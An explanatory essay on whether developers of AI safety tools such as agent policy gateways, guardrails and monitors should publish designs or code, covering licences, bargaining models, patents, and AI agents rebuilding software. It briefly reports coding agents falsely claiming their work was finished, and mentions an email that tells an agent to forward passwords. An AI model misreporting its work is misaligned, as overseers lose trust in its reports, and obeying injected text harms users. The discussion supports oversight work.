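# When developers of AI safety tools release their code: community trust and negotiating leverage

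## What a developer can release, and on what terms

AI safety tooling is software for testing, monitoring, filtering, auditing or governing AI systems. Its developers have to decide how much of it to show outsiders, when, and under what legal terms. For example, a small company with no customers yet might have built a program that screens the actions of AI agents. These are AI systems that carry out tasks by operating other software, such as sending email, editing files or changing database records. The program inspects each action before it happens and blocks those that break rules set by the user. The company could publish a paper or specification now that explains how the screening works and keep the code private, publish the code too, or show neither until it has made a sale.

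Other developers have already released similar tools as open source. Microsoft's free toolkit has a policy engine that intercepts every agent action before execution. In *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026), Microsoft said it hopes to hand the project to a foundation so that no single vendor controls it. Pogorelec (2026), in *Prismor*, described another open-source program, which checks each action that the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Cursor propose and can block it. These free alternatives reduce what the small company gains by keeping its code secret, and they give buyers a reason to ask why they cannot read it.

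### Four kinds of safety tool

Test frameworks run a model or an agent through prepared prompts and tasks and score the results. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) reports on a meeting about openness and safety hosted by Columbia University and Mozilla, and catalogues the tools then available. These include WalledEval, which bundles 35 safety benchmarks, and GOAT, which simulates a hostile user over a whole conversation and varies its attacks.

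Guardrail classifiers are models that check for prohibited content in prompts before another AI model receives them, or in that model's answers before the user does. The surrounding application blocks whatever the classifier flags. Meta released a classifier called Llama Guard and recommends that developers check all inputs and outputs this way. François and colleagues found that most such filters covered only English text for chatbots.

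Monitoring and audit software records each step a system takes in live use, so that someone can later find a fault or reconstruct an incident. François and colleagues found little of it. By November 2026, Agent Security Index, a directory of products for securing agents, listed 13 such tools.

The small company's product is a policy-enforcement gateway, which sits between an agent and the software it operates. *Beyond Training* (2026) defines the mechanism as a written policy that specifies which actions an agent may take, under what conditions, and with what limits on their arguments. Arguments are the values an agent supplies with a command, and they are often what makes a command dangerous. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) gives the example of an agent that manages servers and may use a "scale" command, which changes how many copies of a service are running. Setting the number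 to zero switches the service off, and a plain list of approved commands would allow that. The gateway therefore sends the whole request (agent, user, tool, arguments, and session details) to a policy engine, which decides whether it may proceed.

Many products combine several of these functions, and openness varies considerably by type. Agent Security Index's *State of AI Agent Security Tools, October 2026* (2026) found open-source editions for 79% of gateways and related scanners, 75% of audit tools, 64% of testing tools and 31% of guardrails. Among broader platforms, which find all the agents in a company and enforce policy on them, the figure was one in twelve. These numbers are rough because the directory chooses its own entries and each category has only 12 to 16, so a single product shifts a share by six points or more. Still, they suggest that developers tend to give away components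 and sell the system that manages them.

Releasing a safety tool differs from releasing a powerful AI model. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine its behaviour, gives others the model's capabilities, and the long dispute about open models is mostly about what people might do with them. A developer who publishes a gateway is giving others a way to restrain models and showing how the restraint works. A tool can also be open when the model it works with is closed, or the reverse. François and colleagues point to PAPILLON, an open tool that lets people query closed models without sending them private data, and to Mistral's moderation service, a closed tool that can protect open models. Guardrail classifiers blur the distinction a little because they are models too, but their job is narrow.

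### The parts of a tool

*Unbundling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) argues that "open" and "closed" are poor labels for a whole AI system. It divides a system into seven components: computing hardware, data, source code, model weights, system prompts (the standing instructions given to a model), operational controls and records, and human labour. Each can be open to a different degree, and different parties often control them. Safety tools have fewer components but can be divided in much the same way.

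| Part | What it contains | What a recipient still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Design document | The architecture, specification or method | A working program |
| Source code | The program in the form its developers edit | Any trained model, rules or data the program needs |
| Model weights | The trained numbers inside a classifier | The training data and the code that used it |
| Test cases | Prompts or tasks, with the expected results | Cases that the developer keeps in reserve |
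| Operating policies | The rules for one deployment: what to block, when to ask a person | The engine that applies them |
| Hosted service | Use of the running tool over a network | All of the above, unless the developer releases it separately |

A design release covers only the top row of the table, and a source release covers only the code, whatever the licence. For example, in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) published the design of a gateway from the software company Redpanda Data, with proofs about how its rules combine. They released the code of a simplified prototype but kept the production system private. Their measurements come from the prototype, which they ran against mock versions of two workplace systems, Jira and ServiceNow. Across 3,621 trials, the share of runs in which protected data leaked or a forbidden action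 went through fell from 57.6% to 0.2% in the main comparison, while the share in which the agent did its assigned job fell from 79.1% to 60.9%.

These numbers are useful, and outsiders can read the code behind them. But they do not describe the system Redpanda runs in production, which has controls on live writes and keeps approvals pending until a person decides. Millstone and colleagues acknowledge this and base every empirical claim on the released version. A buyer who treated the paper as evidence about the product would be making an inference that the researchers decline to make.

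### Licences

Publishing code online does not give others the right to use it, because under copyright only the author may copy or modify it unless a licence lets others do so. A developer can license each part of a tool differently. Meta, for example, releases the tests in its *PurpleLlama* safety project under the MIT licence and the project's classifier, Llama Guard, under its own Llama 2 Community License.

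Software is open source when its licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute it for any purpose, including commercially. The usual standard is the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition* (2006), which lists ten criteria. Two of them forbid discrimination against persons or groups and against fields of endeavour, so the small company could not release its gateway as open source and also bar a rival, an arms maker or a criminal gang from using it. The Open Source Initiative acknowledges this in its FAQ: "Giving everyone freedom means giving evil people freedom, too." Recipients also get a perpetual right to fork the code, which means continuing it independently of the original developer.

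Source-available software is code that people can read but whose licence restricts some uses. Nobel and colleagues describe licences that prohibit modification, redistribution or commercial use unless the developer agrees. The developer gets some credit for transparency because outsiders can still look for flaws, but outsiders have less reason to improve the code or build on it. One tool in Agent Security Index's October count carried the Elastic License 2.0, which forbids offering the software to others as a hosted service. Such terms are meant to stop a large cloud company from taking the code and selling it to the developer's own customers.

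Customers of closed software get a compiled program or access over a network, under a contract. The developer may still show the source to one buyer under a confidentiality agreement. Closed products can contain open parts. Agent Security Index's *Agent runtime security & posture* reports that in October 2026 Cisco published Quarry, a rule language and engine for detecting multi-step attacks in the records of what agents did, but kept AI Defense, the product that uses it, commercial. Some material stays closed for reasons that have little to do with sales. François and colleagues note that filters for child-abuse images depend on databases of digital fingerprints of known images, and that developers need permission to access these databases even when the matching algorithm is open.

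Open-source licences also differ in what they require of people who change the code. A permissive licence, such as MIT or Apache 2.0, requires little more than attribution. According to Blue Oak Council's *The Blue Oak Guide to Copyleft*, anyone may build new software on the code and sell it under commercial terms, or keep it secret within an organisation. A bank or a competitor could adapt the small company's gateway to its own systems and never share the changes. Open Source Initiative's *Permissive and Copyleft Are Not Antonyms* argues that all open-source licences permit any use and proposes "non-reciprocal" instead of "permissive", but the older word is still in common use. Permissive licences are common in this market. Of the 36 licences that Agent Security Index recorded in October, 20 were Apache 2.0 and 12 were MIT.

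Copyleft licences require certain derived works to carry the same terms as the original. The best known, the GNU General Public License (GPL), requires anyone who distributes a modified version of a program to license all of it under the GPL, including the new code. The GNU Project's *What is Copyleft?* describes the intended effect on employers: a firm that would rather turn an employee's improvements into a private product learns that it cannot legally distribute them that way, and usually releases them. The duty arises on distribution, so a company that runs a modified gateway only on its own servers does not have to share its changes. The Affero version (AGPL) extends the duty to people who use the modified program over a network, so it would apply to a rival selling the gateway as a hosted service. The Mozilla Public License is milder and applies file by file, so the rest of a program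 can carry other terms.

According to the Open Source Initiative, many commercial developers avoid the strongest copyleft licences because compliance can rule out business models that depend on withholding code. The copyright owner can make money from that reluctance by offering the same code on other terms. Nobel and colleagues cite Instructure, an education-technology company that publishes a copyleft edition of its software and sells a proprietary one with extra features.

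### Trust, leverage and the parties

Community trust is the willingness of outside users and researchers to rely on a tool and contribute to it, based on what they can check and what the developer has committed to. Part of that trust comes from the licence. *Permission Beyond Licensing*, an essay on open-source projects run by a single company, lists questions that prospective contributors ask themselves, including whether the open-source licence covers all the code and whether they can use the business model they prefer. The essay argues that if part of the code stays proprietary, developers who would want to improve or deploy that part will probably avoid the open parts too. This is a judgement from experience, not measurement, but it gives the small company a reason to hesitate before opening only half of its gateway.

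A developer's commitments cover what users cannot learn by inspecting the code, above all whether anyone will maintain it next year. Agent Security Index lists as archived and unmaintained LLM Guard, a guardrail tool whose maker, Protect AI, has since changed owners. Its users may still read, copy and repair the code, but they have to do the repairs themselves.

Negotiating leverage is what a developer can still grant, refuse or threaten when bargaining with a buyer, funder, AI company or government. Before any release, the developer can refuse access to everything. After an open-source release, it can no longer refuse anyone that version of the code, though it may still have future versions, support, a hosted service or staff expertise to offer. A release that builds trust can therefore reduce leverage. How much it does so varies, because a developer has little leverage to lose if nobody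 trusts its tool or if a buyer could replace its secret code with a free download.

The outsiders want different things. Researchers want to inspect a tool, reproduce its results and publish what they find. They seldom pay, but paying customers may listen to them. Enterprise users, who install the tool in their companies' systems, need it to work, to stay maintained and to impose no unwelcome legal duties. AI companies make the models and agents that the tools restrain. One of them may be the small company's customer, its partner in connecting the gateway to an agent, or its competitor. Microsoft could be all three, because it supplies software for building agents and gives away a toolkit for governing them. Large firms can also have commercial motives for opening their code. Nobel and colleagues interpret Meta's release of its Llama models as an attempt to make its design the industry standard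 and to undercut rivals who charge for access.

Governments buy tools, fund them and regulate the systems the tools protect. Nobel and colleagues observe that procurement policies have long treated access to source code as a proxy for transparency and security, which favours developers who can show their code. Acquirers buy the whole firm, including its staff, customers, copyrights and anything it has not yet released. Of the 83 tools in Agent Security Index's October count, 23 had an acquisition on record, and in 14 of those records the earliest date is in 2026. They include the purchase of Guardrails AI by Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers, announced in September, and the purchase of Arize Phoenix by the monitoring company Dynatrace, completed on October 1.

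## Why a developer might publish the design and hold back the code

Suppose the small company wants to sell its gateway to a larger software firm. If it describes the gateway vaguely, the firm cannot tell whether it is better than the free ones, but if it explains everything, the firm's engineers can build their own. Anyone who sells information faces this problem, which Arrow (1962) called a paradox in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*: "its value for the purchaser is not known until he has the information", and by then he has it for free. Publishing the design without the code is a compromise that shows some of what the company knows and leaves it something to sell.

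Arrow added that a seller with legal rights over the use of the information avoids the problem. But he thought such rights always have gaps, because anyone who uses information productively reveals part of it. Without such rights, a buyer may judge the information by what similar information has usually been worth, which favors makers of poor tools over makers of good ones.

A confidentiality agreement often fails to protect a small company that describes its idea to a buyer, as Anton and Yao (2008) explain in *Attracting Skeptical Buyers*. A court would have to establish who knew what and when, and whether the buyer used what it heard, which is hard if the buyer was already developing something similar. Buyers dislike these agreements for the same reason, because signing one exposes them to a lawsuit over their own work. Anton and Yao cite a 1996 survey in which nearly half of 243 corporations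 would not look at an unsolicited idea unless the inventor waived confidentiality, and they name Microsoft and IBM among the firms where waivers are normal. A typical waiver leaves patent and copyright claims intact, so the small company could still sue a firm that copied its code, but not one that used an idea from its sales pitch.

### Partial disclosure and a bond

In *The Sale of Ideas* (2002), the economists James Anton and Dennis Yao worked out when a seller can show part of an idea and get paid for the rest. They consider a seller with no legal protection and two rival firms trying to develop the same product. A firm that succeeds alone wins a prize, Π, but if both succeed, competition reduces their profits to zero.

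Each firm would succeed with probability α using its own knowledge, and with probability θ using everything the seller knows. The firms know α, but only the seller knows θ. The firms suspect that some sellers have nothing useful to offer, in which case θ equals α. The seller also has a bond, L, the most it can afford to lose if the idea proves worthless.

1. The seller discloses some of its know-how to both firms. Either of them can now succeed with probability r, whether or not it buys anything.
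2. Each firm infers θ from the size of the disclosure and offers a contract. A court could not verify how much know-how changed hands, so the contract depends only on results. It sets one payment for the case where the buyer wins the prize and another for the case where it does not. The second payment can run from the seller to the buyer, up to L.
3. The seller accepts one offer and transfers the rest of its know-how to that firm alone.
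4. The firms succeed or fail, and the parties settle the contract.

The firm that wins the bidding succeeds alone with probability θ(1 − r), and the other firm does so with probability r(1 − θ). The difference is θ − r, so winning the contract is worth (θ − r)Π, and competition pushes the bids up to that amount. The seller therefore earns only the value of what it withheld.

It would therefore like to disclose very little. But the firms judge the seller by its disclosure, and if a small disclosure were enough to suggest great knowledge, sellers with little knowledge would make it too. Anton and Yao look for a disclosure rule from which no seller gains by departing. When αΠ > L, so that the bond is small relative to the prize, the rule is

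φ(θ) = L/Π + (1 − L/(αΠ))θ

where φ(θ) is the r that a seller with know-how θ chooses. The seller's expected payoff is (θ − α)L/α.

If α = 0.2, Π = $100m, L = $5m and θ = 0.6, the condition holds because αΠ is $20m. The seller discloses enough to raise both firms' chances from 0.2 to 0.5, then sells the remaining 0.1 for an expected $10m. With full legal protection, it could have earned 0.4 × $100m, or $40m. The contract pays the seller $45m if the buyer wins the prize and charges it $5m otherwise. The buyer wins with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so the seller expects 0.3 × $45m − 0.7 × $5m = $10m.

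These terms remove the reward for bluffing. A seller whose know-how is worth only 0.5 could disclose all of it and pass for the better seller. It would then have nothing left to transfer, so the buyer's chance of the prize would be 0.25. The seller would expect 0.25 × $45m − 0.75 × $5m = $7.5m, the same amount it would expect under the formula if it disclosed honestly.

| Case (θ = 0.6 throughout) | α | Π | L | Disclosure r | Seller's expected payoff |
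|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.2 | $100m | $5m | 0.50 | $10m |
| Larger bond | 0.2 | $100m | $10m | 0.40 | $20m |
| No bond | 0.2 | $100m | $0 | 0.60 | $0 |
| Larger prize | 0.2 | $200m | $5m | 0.55 | $10m |
| More capable buyers | 0.3 | $100m | $5m | 0.55 | $5m |

A larger bond makes bluffing more expensive, so a good seller can prove itself by disclosing less. With $10m at risk, the seller discloses 0.4 and earns $20m. As the bond approaches $20m, the seller needs to disclose almost nothing of value, and its payoff approaches the full $40m.

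A seller without a bond ends up disclosing everything. The contract can pay for success but cannot charge for failure, so a bluffer loses nothing. If the 0.6 seller could earn money by withholding something, a seller with 0.5 could copy its disclosure, accept the same contract and expect five-sixths as much. A seller with slightly less could copy that one, and so on down to a seller with nothing useful. Competing firms that recognise this last seller will not pay it, so no seller above it can earn anything either. Each seller can prove its worth only by disclosing all it knows, which leaves it nothing to sell. Anton and Yao note that a seller without a bond still earns something if the firms are sure that every seller has something valuable, but buyers in a young market full of untested safety products cannot be sure of that.

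The size of the prize doesn't change the seller's payoff. If the prize doubles to $200m, the firms will bid more for the same withheld know-how. That makes bluffing more tempting, so the honest seller has to disclose 0.55 to stay believable, and still earns $10m. In this model, a developer with little capital gains nothing by working on a more lucrative problem.

A bond can take forms other than cash. Anton and Yao's examples are an inventor who joins the buyer on a low salary with stock options, and a small firm that changes hands as part of the sale. Founders of a safety company who accept an acquirer's shares instead of cash also put something at risk. So does a vendor that promises to refund its fees if the gateway fails an agreed test, provided it has the money to pay.

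### Payment for silence

Anton and Yao's first model of the problem, in *Expropriation and Inventions* (1994), gives poor sellers better prospects. In the model, an inventor with little wealth can expect a sizable share of an invention's market value by revealing it to a buyer before they agree on any contract. The buyer can then use the invention for free, but pays the inventor not to take it to a rival.

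Anton and Yao (2005), in *Markets for Partially Contractible Knowledge*, call this the blackmail model. The threat is credible because, if the buyer offers less than roughly what each firm would earn with both holding the invention, the inventor and the rival can agree a contract that benefits them both. The threat's strength therefore depends on the profits two competing firms could make. If competition would reduce those profits to zero, as in the 2002 model, the rival has no reason to pay and the first buyer has nothing to fear. Putting money at risk through a bond helps the seller in the 2002 model but can hurt here, because it makes it easier for the buyer to design a contract that neutralises the threat.

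A developer of safety tools could threaten to release its code to everyone instead. The release would hurt the buyer more than a sale to one rival, but the threat is harder to believe, because nobody pays for a public release and the developer would also lose its chance of selling to the rival. In one version of the 2002 paper's model, the seller approaches one firm privately and earns as much as it would in the open, because it could otherwise disclose the same part to both firms and start an auction. But "public" disclosure in that model reaches only two bidders and leaves them something to bid for, while an open-source release of the whole program gives everyone the code and leaves nothing to bid for.

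The threat to release the code is much more believable from a developer that would like to publish anyway. *Strategic Disclosure in the Patent System* (Lichtman, Baker and Kraus, 2000) analyses a similar bargain between firms racing for a patent, in which the trailing firm threatens to publish its research and so spoil the leader's application. It argues that Arrow's paradox does not apply, because the trailing firm can show the leader the finished article during the talks and lose nothing by doing so. If the talks fail, it publishes as planned, and if they succeed, it shreds the article. A non-profit developer, or a company whose grant favours open publication, could bargain in the same way over its code, but a company that cares only about revenue would have trouble convincing anyone that it would carry out the threat.

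Even a believable threat may not be worth paying to avoid. Parchomovsky (2000) argued in *Publish or Perish* that firms in a patent race may do best to publish to stop someone else from winning. According to Lichtman and colleagues, he doubted that the leader would pay to prevent this, because paying one rival would attract threats from others, many of them empty. Free gateways already exist, so a vendor may not care much about one more. A bank that wants a gateway only to control its own agents has even less reason to pay for silence, since it loses little if other banks use the same program and might gain from their bug fixes. The threat works on a firm that hopes to sell the tool or keep it from competitors. If that firm pays, the developer has agreed to keep a safety tool from other people, and the researchers whose trust the developer wants may hold that against it.

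### Copyright, secrecy and patents

The small company has more protection than the sellers in these models. A buyer can also try a program without reading its source, which is impossible with a bare idea. The company could let a buyer's agent send the "scale" command with a zero through a hosted copy of the gateway, so the buyer would see the command blocked without learning how. Arrow's paradox is therefore milder for software than for pure ideas. It does not disappear, because a buyer who has seen a few successful demonstrations still knows little about untested cases.

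Copyright protects code but not the ideas in it. The US Copyright Act excludes any "idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation", and European Union law likewise leaves the ideas and principles behind a program free for others to use. A rival that reads the published design of the gateway may write its own version, but it may not copy the company's source files. Publishing the code would reveal many ideas that a design document omits, such as how the gateway handles a malformed request, and a rival could then express those ideas in its own code. Copyright may also protect new programs less than it used to. A US appeals court held in 2025 that a copyrighted work needs a human author, so a company whose coding agents wrote most of the gateway might have trouble enforcing rights over the parts they wrote, which gives it more reason to keep them secret.

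Trade-secret law protects useful business information that competitors do not have, as long as its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A company permanently loses that protection for anything it publishes. It can still keep secret the details it leaves out of the paper, such as the attack patterns that defeated early versions or the settings that keep false alarms down. However, the law does not stop a rival from discovering those details independently or by taking apart a lawfully obtained product.

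*Little patents and big secrets* (Anton and Yao, 2004) models how a firm divides an invention between disclosure and secrecy when legal protection is weak. In the model, firms patent and fully disclose small improvements, but rely more on secrecy as inventions become more important. They also disclose to impress competitors. Anton and Yao suggest that Ford may have revealed so much unprotected detail about its moving assembly line partly to show other carmakers how low its costs were. So a company that releases a detailed design may think the design is not its most valuable asset, or may be confident of staying ahead, and an outsider cannot easily tell which.

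A patent could protect the design itself, but publishing the design before filing can forfeit that protection in some countries. In the United States, inventors may file up to one year after their own publication. The European Patent Convention has no general grace period. Anything available to the public anywhere in the world before the filing date counts against an application, including the inventor's own paper or conference talk, with narrow exceptions for abuses such as a breach of confidence and for certain international exhibitions. If the small company posts its design on Monday and files on Tuesday, it may still get a US patent, but it can no longer get a European patent on what it posted. If it files before publishing, it can still seek both, and it has twelve months to file in other countries while keeping the original filing date.

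Many small developers will decide that a patent is not worth the cost. The US Supreme Court held in *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014) that carrying out an abstract idea on an ordinary computer does not make it patentable, and the European Patent Convention excludes computer programs "as such". A patent would also give a developer less leverage in later negotiations if it released the code under Apache 2.0, which grants users a license to the contributors' relevant patents.

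Publishing a design can also stop others from patenting it. Lichtman and colleagues mention inventors who disclose just enough to block other firms' patents and keep the rest as a trade secret. A company with no buyer in mind could still publish its architecture and withhold its code for this reason. Lichtman and colleagues expected trailing firms to have few chances to block a leader's patent, because US law in 2000 favoured whoever invented first. Congress has since changed the law to favour the first inventor to file, so a rival's publication is now more dangerous to a firm that delays filing.

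Anton and Yao's 2005 paper covers the sale of an idea that has one part the law protects and another it does not. It finds that selling the protected part first always earns the seller more than selling both together, because the proceeds of the first sale add to the bond for the second. The small company might therefore license its code to a customer first, and sell its unprotected knowledge of how agents misbehave later. But Anton and Yao assume that nobody can use the protected part without a licence. Copyright does not stop a rival from writing its own program, and coding agents have made that much cheaper.

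### Rebuilding a tool from its design

Several research groups tested in 2026 whether AI agents can recreate software without its source code. They gave the agents different starting materials, but none used a published paper about a safety tool. In *ProgramBench*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a working program and its documentation and asked them to write new code that behaved the same way. In results from May, no model fully solved any of the 200 tasks, and the best model passed 95% of the tests on only 3% of tasks.

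AI models did better with larger budgets in *MirrorCode*, a benchmark that the research group Epoch AI built with the evaluator METR. Claude Opus 4.7 recreated a bioinformatics program of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours for $251, and its version passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests. Epoch AI estimates that a human engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The same model had the top score, 56%, when The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* appeared, but every model still failed the most complex programs. The models also had two advantages that a reader of a design paper lacks. According to Epoch AI, they could run the original program as often as they liked and compare its output with their own. They may also have seen the code in training, because the originals were open source. A company that has never released its code denies rivals both advantages, unless it lets them use a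 hosted version.

The closest test to a design release is *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, September 2026). Liu and colleagues gave agents a written specification and three worked examples, with no source code, and asked for 13 industrial programs, including an accounting ledger and a circuit simulator. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 passed all 13, and Opus 5 did so for $76 in total. The pass on the fluid-dynamics task means little, because a 134-line program that only evaluated formulas from the specification could satisfy the checks. Liu and colleagues also had Fable 5.1 plan, write and repair a toolchain of six connected modules for programming industrial controllers. The toolchain cost about $39 and passed all nine acceptance checks.

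These programs covered only core functions, and the specifications drew on public standards, which are usually more exact than a research paper. Sas, Mitrović and colleagues (2026) tested looser documents in *The Code of Theseus*. They had an AI model write design documents for 29 existing Python libraries and then asked a low-cost coding agent to rebuild the libraries. In every run, the agent received a statement of purpose, a list of the names the tests would call, and 30% of the tests. In some runs, it also received the requirements and architecture. These extra documents made the new code's structure more like the original's but barely changed how well it worked. The agent passed 35.8% of the hidden tests with them and 33.7% without, a difference that could be due to chance. The agent often ran out of its allotted steps, and an evaluator found that the documents were often inaccurate,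 so a careful design by the original developers might help more. Still, an agent apparently learns little from a diagram of a program's components about exactly what each component must do.

Results were also weak when the goal was harder to specify. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSWE*, asked coding agents to build other agents from written requirements. None came close to meeting the requirements. Common faults included code that looked complete but did little when run, and unsupported claims that the work was finished. Xu and Yu (2026), in *SWE-Recreation*, limited agents to viewing an application's screen and operating it by pointer and keyboard. Across 54 websites and Android apps, the best system fully reproduced 22.9% of the required behaviours. A rival with only a trial account for the small company's control panel would be in much the same position.

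A policy engine is probably one of the easier things to rebuild, because its developers can specify exactly which decision each request should get. Details such as precise rules and worked examples make a design paper useful to reviewers, but also to a competitor with a coding agent. Connections to dozens of workplace systems would take longer, because each system has quirks that the paper won't cover. Testing would also still take a lot of work. A rebuilt gateway that looks complete but lets some forbidden actions through is worse than an unfinished one, because people will rely on it. Such faults are hard to check for, even for specialists. Liu and colleagues found 28 defects in their own grading programs, two of which had accepted incorrect work.

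In the 2002 model's terms, coding agents increase α, the buyers' chance of succeeding without the seller. If α rises from 0.2 to 0.3 in the starting case, the seller has to disclose 0.55 instead of 0.5, and its expected payoff falls from $10m to $5m. Holding back the code of a well-specified component therefore preserves less bargaining power than it did a few years ago. Most of the remaining power comes from the parts that a design does not capture.

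### Ordinary reasons to publish the design first

Developers also publish designs before code for reasons unrelated to bargaining. The simplest is that the code is not ready. A prototype may run only on its author's computer, lack instructions, or depend on a database that nobody else has. Releasing it too early brings questions and complaints that take time away from finishing it. If the prototype is a safety tool, someone might also install it and trust it to block actions that it does not yet check. Redpanda gave outsiders a simplified prototype to run without presenting it as the finished product.

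Security review takes time too. Source files often contain passwords or access keys that a programmer pasted in during testing, and these remain in the project's history after someone deletes them from the current version. The code may also have faults that would let an agent bypass the gateway. Before release, the company can look for these faults and fix them in any copies that customers already run. It cannot recall the code after release, because other people will have downloaded it.

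The developer may not own everything in the program. A contractor may have written one module without assigning the copyright, or a university may have a claim on work that its staff did. A customer's contract may restrict what the developer can reveal about the customer's systems. The program may include a library whose licence conflicts with the one the developer wants to use, or a copyleft library whose conditions did not matter while the program stayed in-house. Before releasing the code, the developer must get permission from each owner or write a replacement. A design document raises fewer of these questions, since it can describe what a module does without reproducing it.

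Getting comments early is the only reason to publish the design as soon as possible. If the gateway approves commands by name and ignores their arguments, a reviewer can point this out while the fix only requires editing a paragraph. Once customers have written hundreds of rules in the old format, the same fix could break all of them. Reviewers can also explain what they would need to adopt the tool, such as a record format their audit software can read.

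All of these reasons should weaken as the company finishes the work, completes its review and settles who owns the code, but a wish to keep something to sell can last as long as there might be a buyer. If customers are already running the code and it is still private two years after the design was published, unfinished work is no longer a likely explanation.

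## What outsiders can check from a design, from code and from a running system

The small company claims that its gateway will block an agent that tries to switch off a service by setting its number of copies to zero. This is true only if the written rules forbid the command, the program follows the rules, and both the copy customers install and any hosted version come from that program. An outsider can check the rules from a design document, but needs more access to check the rest.

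| What outsiders get | What they can check | What they still take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Design document | Whether the rules, if followed, would block the command | That a program follows the rules |
| Trial of a running copy | How the tool handles the requests they send | How it handles everything else |
| Code shown to selected reviewers | The reviewers' published conclusions | The reviewers' skill and independence, and any evidence left out |
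| Public code | Whether the program follows the rules | That the installed or hosted copy comes from this code |
| Reproducible build | Whether the installed copy comes from this code | What the developer runs on its own servers |
| Proof of running code | Which program a server is running | The chip maker, and whatever the proof leaves out |

A developer can let outsiders check a running system without publishing all of its code. Apple, for example, lets them verify which programs some of its servers run but has published only part of the source code.

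### Design documents

A reader can work through a design by hand to check whether one rule can override another, or what the gateway does with a request when the policy engine fails to respond. Readers can check Redpanda's proofs about how its rules combine in the same way. But a proof about rules applies to a program only if the program implements them correctly, and a design would not show a coding mistake such as the fault in OpenHunterAI's scanner.

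Voxiferi Labs, a UK research group, described a safety tool before publishing any code. Vaughan-Nichols (2026) reported on the proposed tool, the Ingress Gateway, on 16 September in *Voxiferi wants to stop bad AI data at the door*. The design places it between a source of data and the system that uses the data, such as a training pipeline or a program that fetches documents and adds them to a model's prompt. The gateway checks each incoming record against a policy and scores its structure and how much processing it will likely need. It then either lets the record through with a signed audit trail or quarantines it. It does not repair records, so it quarantines or rejects any with a missing or ambiguous field. The application waits during the check, and the gateway can run as a separate service or as a library that the application calls.

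The design is detailed enough for outsiders to raise some doubts. A well-formed email can still tell an agent to forward the company's passwords. A format check would pass that email, so the policy would also have to judge what the text means, which guardrail classifiers already struggle to do. The library version protects only the parts of an application where a programmer remembered to call it.

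Outsiders can also check one of Voxiferi's arguments without its code. Its chief evangelist, John Mark Walker, says that half the documents in major training datasets are duplicates and a quarter are corrupted, synthetic or contaminated. He cites findings from What's In My Big Data, an open-source toolkit for analysing text datasets. Vaughan-Nichols doubts that the percentages apply to all such datasets, but anyone who can get the data can run the toolkit to check them.

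Nobody can test Voxiferi's claims about performance without a working program. The company believes the gateway will reduce the amount of data a model has to process and block some attacks. To test the first claim, outsiders would have to run real data through the gateway and count the good records it quarantined by mistake, since quarantining good records also reduces the data. To test the second, they would have to try known attacks and new ones devised by people who have read the validation code and looked for gaps. They would also need to measure the delay for each record and find out whether an administrator could rewrite the signed audit trail.

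Six days later, there was some code to test. *Voxiferi introduces VoxWall as an 'AI ingress firewall' for bad data* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reported that Voxiferi had released an early test version of VoxWall under the Mozilla licence. It is unclear whether VoxWall is the Ingress Gateway under another name, but the article describes it in much the same terms, as a program that validates records, assesses their usefulness and cost, and forwards or quarantines them. The company calls it "purely a perimeter firewall" that refuses things like malicious model files and unsafe tool calls. Users need one of two other products, VoxGate or VoxSuite, to measure the structure of data and score where it came from, and the article gives no licence or release date for either. The public code may therefore lack the scoring behind Voxiferi's claim about reducing data.

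Vaughan-Nichols put the number of downloads at 110,000 but wrote that a practical assessment would depend on implementation details not yet available. He gave no reason for the order of the two announcements, and they were only six days apart, which is too short a gap to infer one.

### A dispute over an unpublished design

In April 2020, European researchers building COVID-19 contact-tracing apps quarrelled over whether to publish a design. The apps would use Bluetooth to record which phones had been near each other, then warn people who had met someone with the virus. A large consortium called PEPP-PT announced its plans on 1 April, and DP-3T, a group within it, put a full protocol online a few days later. In DP-3T's design, each phone calculated whether its owner had been exposed. PEPP-PT also considered designs in which a central server did this, but it had published little about them.

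DP-3T's openness brought criticism almost at once. On 8 April the cryptographer Serge Vaudenay published an analysis arguing that the protocol could expose people who reported an infection. The DP-3T team replied in writing, and later versions of its paper included a second design that made an infected person's Bluetooth signals harder to link. People outside PEPP-PT could not scrutinise its central design in the same way.

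In mid-April, PEPP-PT removed DP-3T from its website without explanation. Several research institutions left, and the epidemiologist Marcel Salathé said that the consortium was not open or transparent enough. PEPP-PT published technical documents over the next few days, but about 300 scientists then signed a letter asking for protocols and code that the public could analyse, including any parts that companies supplied. Germany had favoured a centralised approach but switched to a decentralised one on 26 April. It released its app's code before the launch in June.

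PEPP-PT lost partners it needed because of its secrecy, but secrecy probably did not decide the outcome alone. Apple and Google were building decentralised contact tracing into their phones, and Apple refused to relax the Bluetooth limits that made a central system work badly on iPhones. France went ahead with a central design anyway, after its researchers had published the protocol. The scientists objected to both central servers and secrecy, and the effects of the two can't be separated in this episode.

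### Code shown to selected reviewers

A developer that does not want to publish its code can let a few outsiders read it in confidence. The small company could hire a security firm to compare the gateway's code with its design and publish a report. Competitors would learn little, and buyers would have evidence beyond the company's own claims, though how much would depend on what the reviewers were allowed to publish.

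AI companies tried several versions of these terms in 2026. They were opening up evidence about their models and safeguards, including internal monitoring software, which is broader than the code of one tool, but a small developer would face the same questions. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, was getting access similar to an employee's. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing and training, was commercially sensitive. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, but Boero's *Six évaluateurs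 indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that it cannot veto their conclusions.

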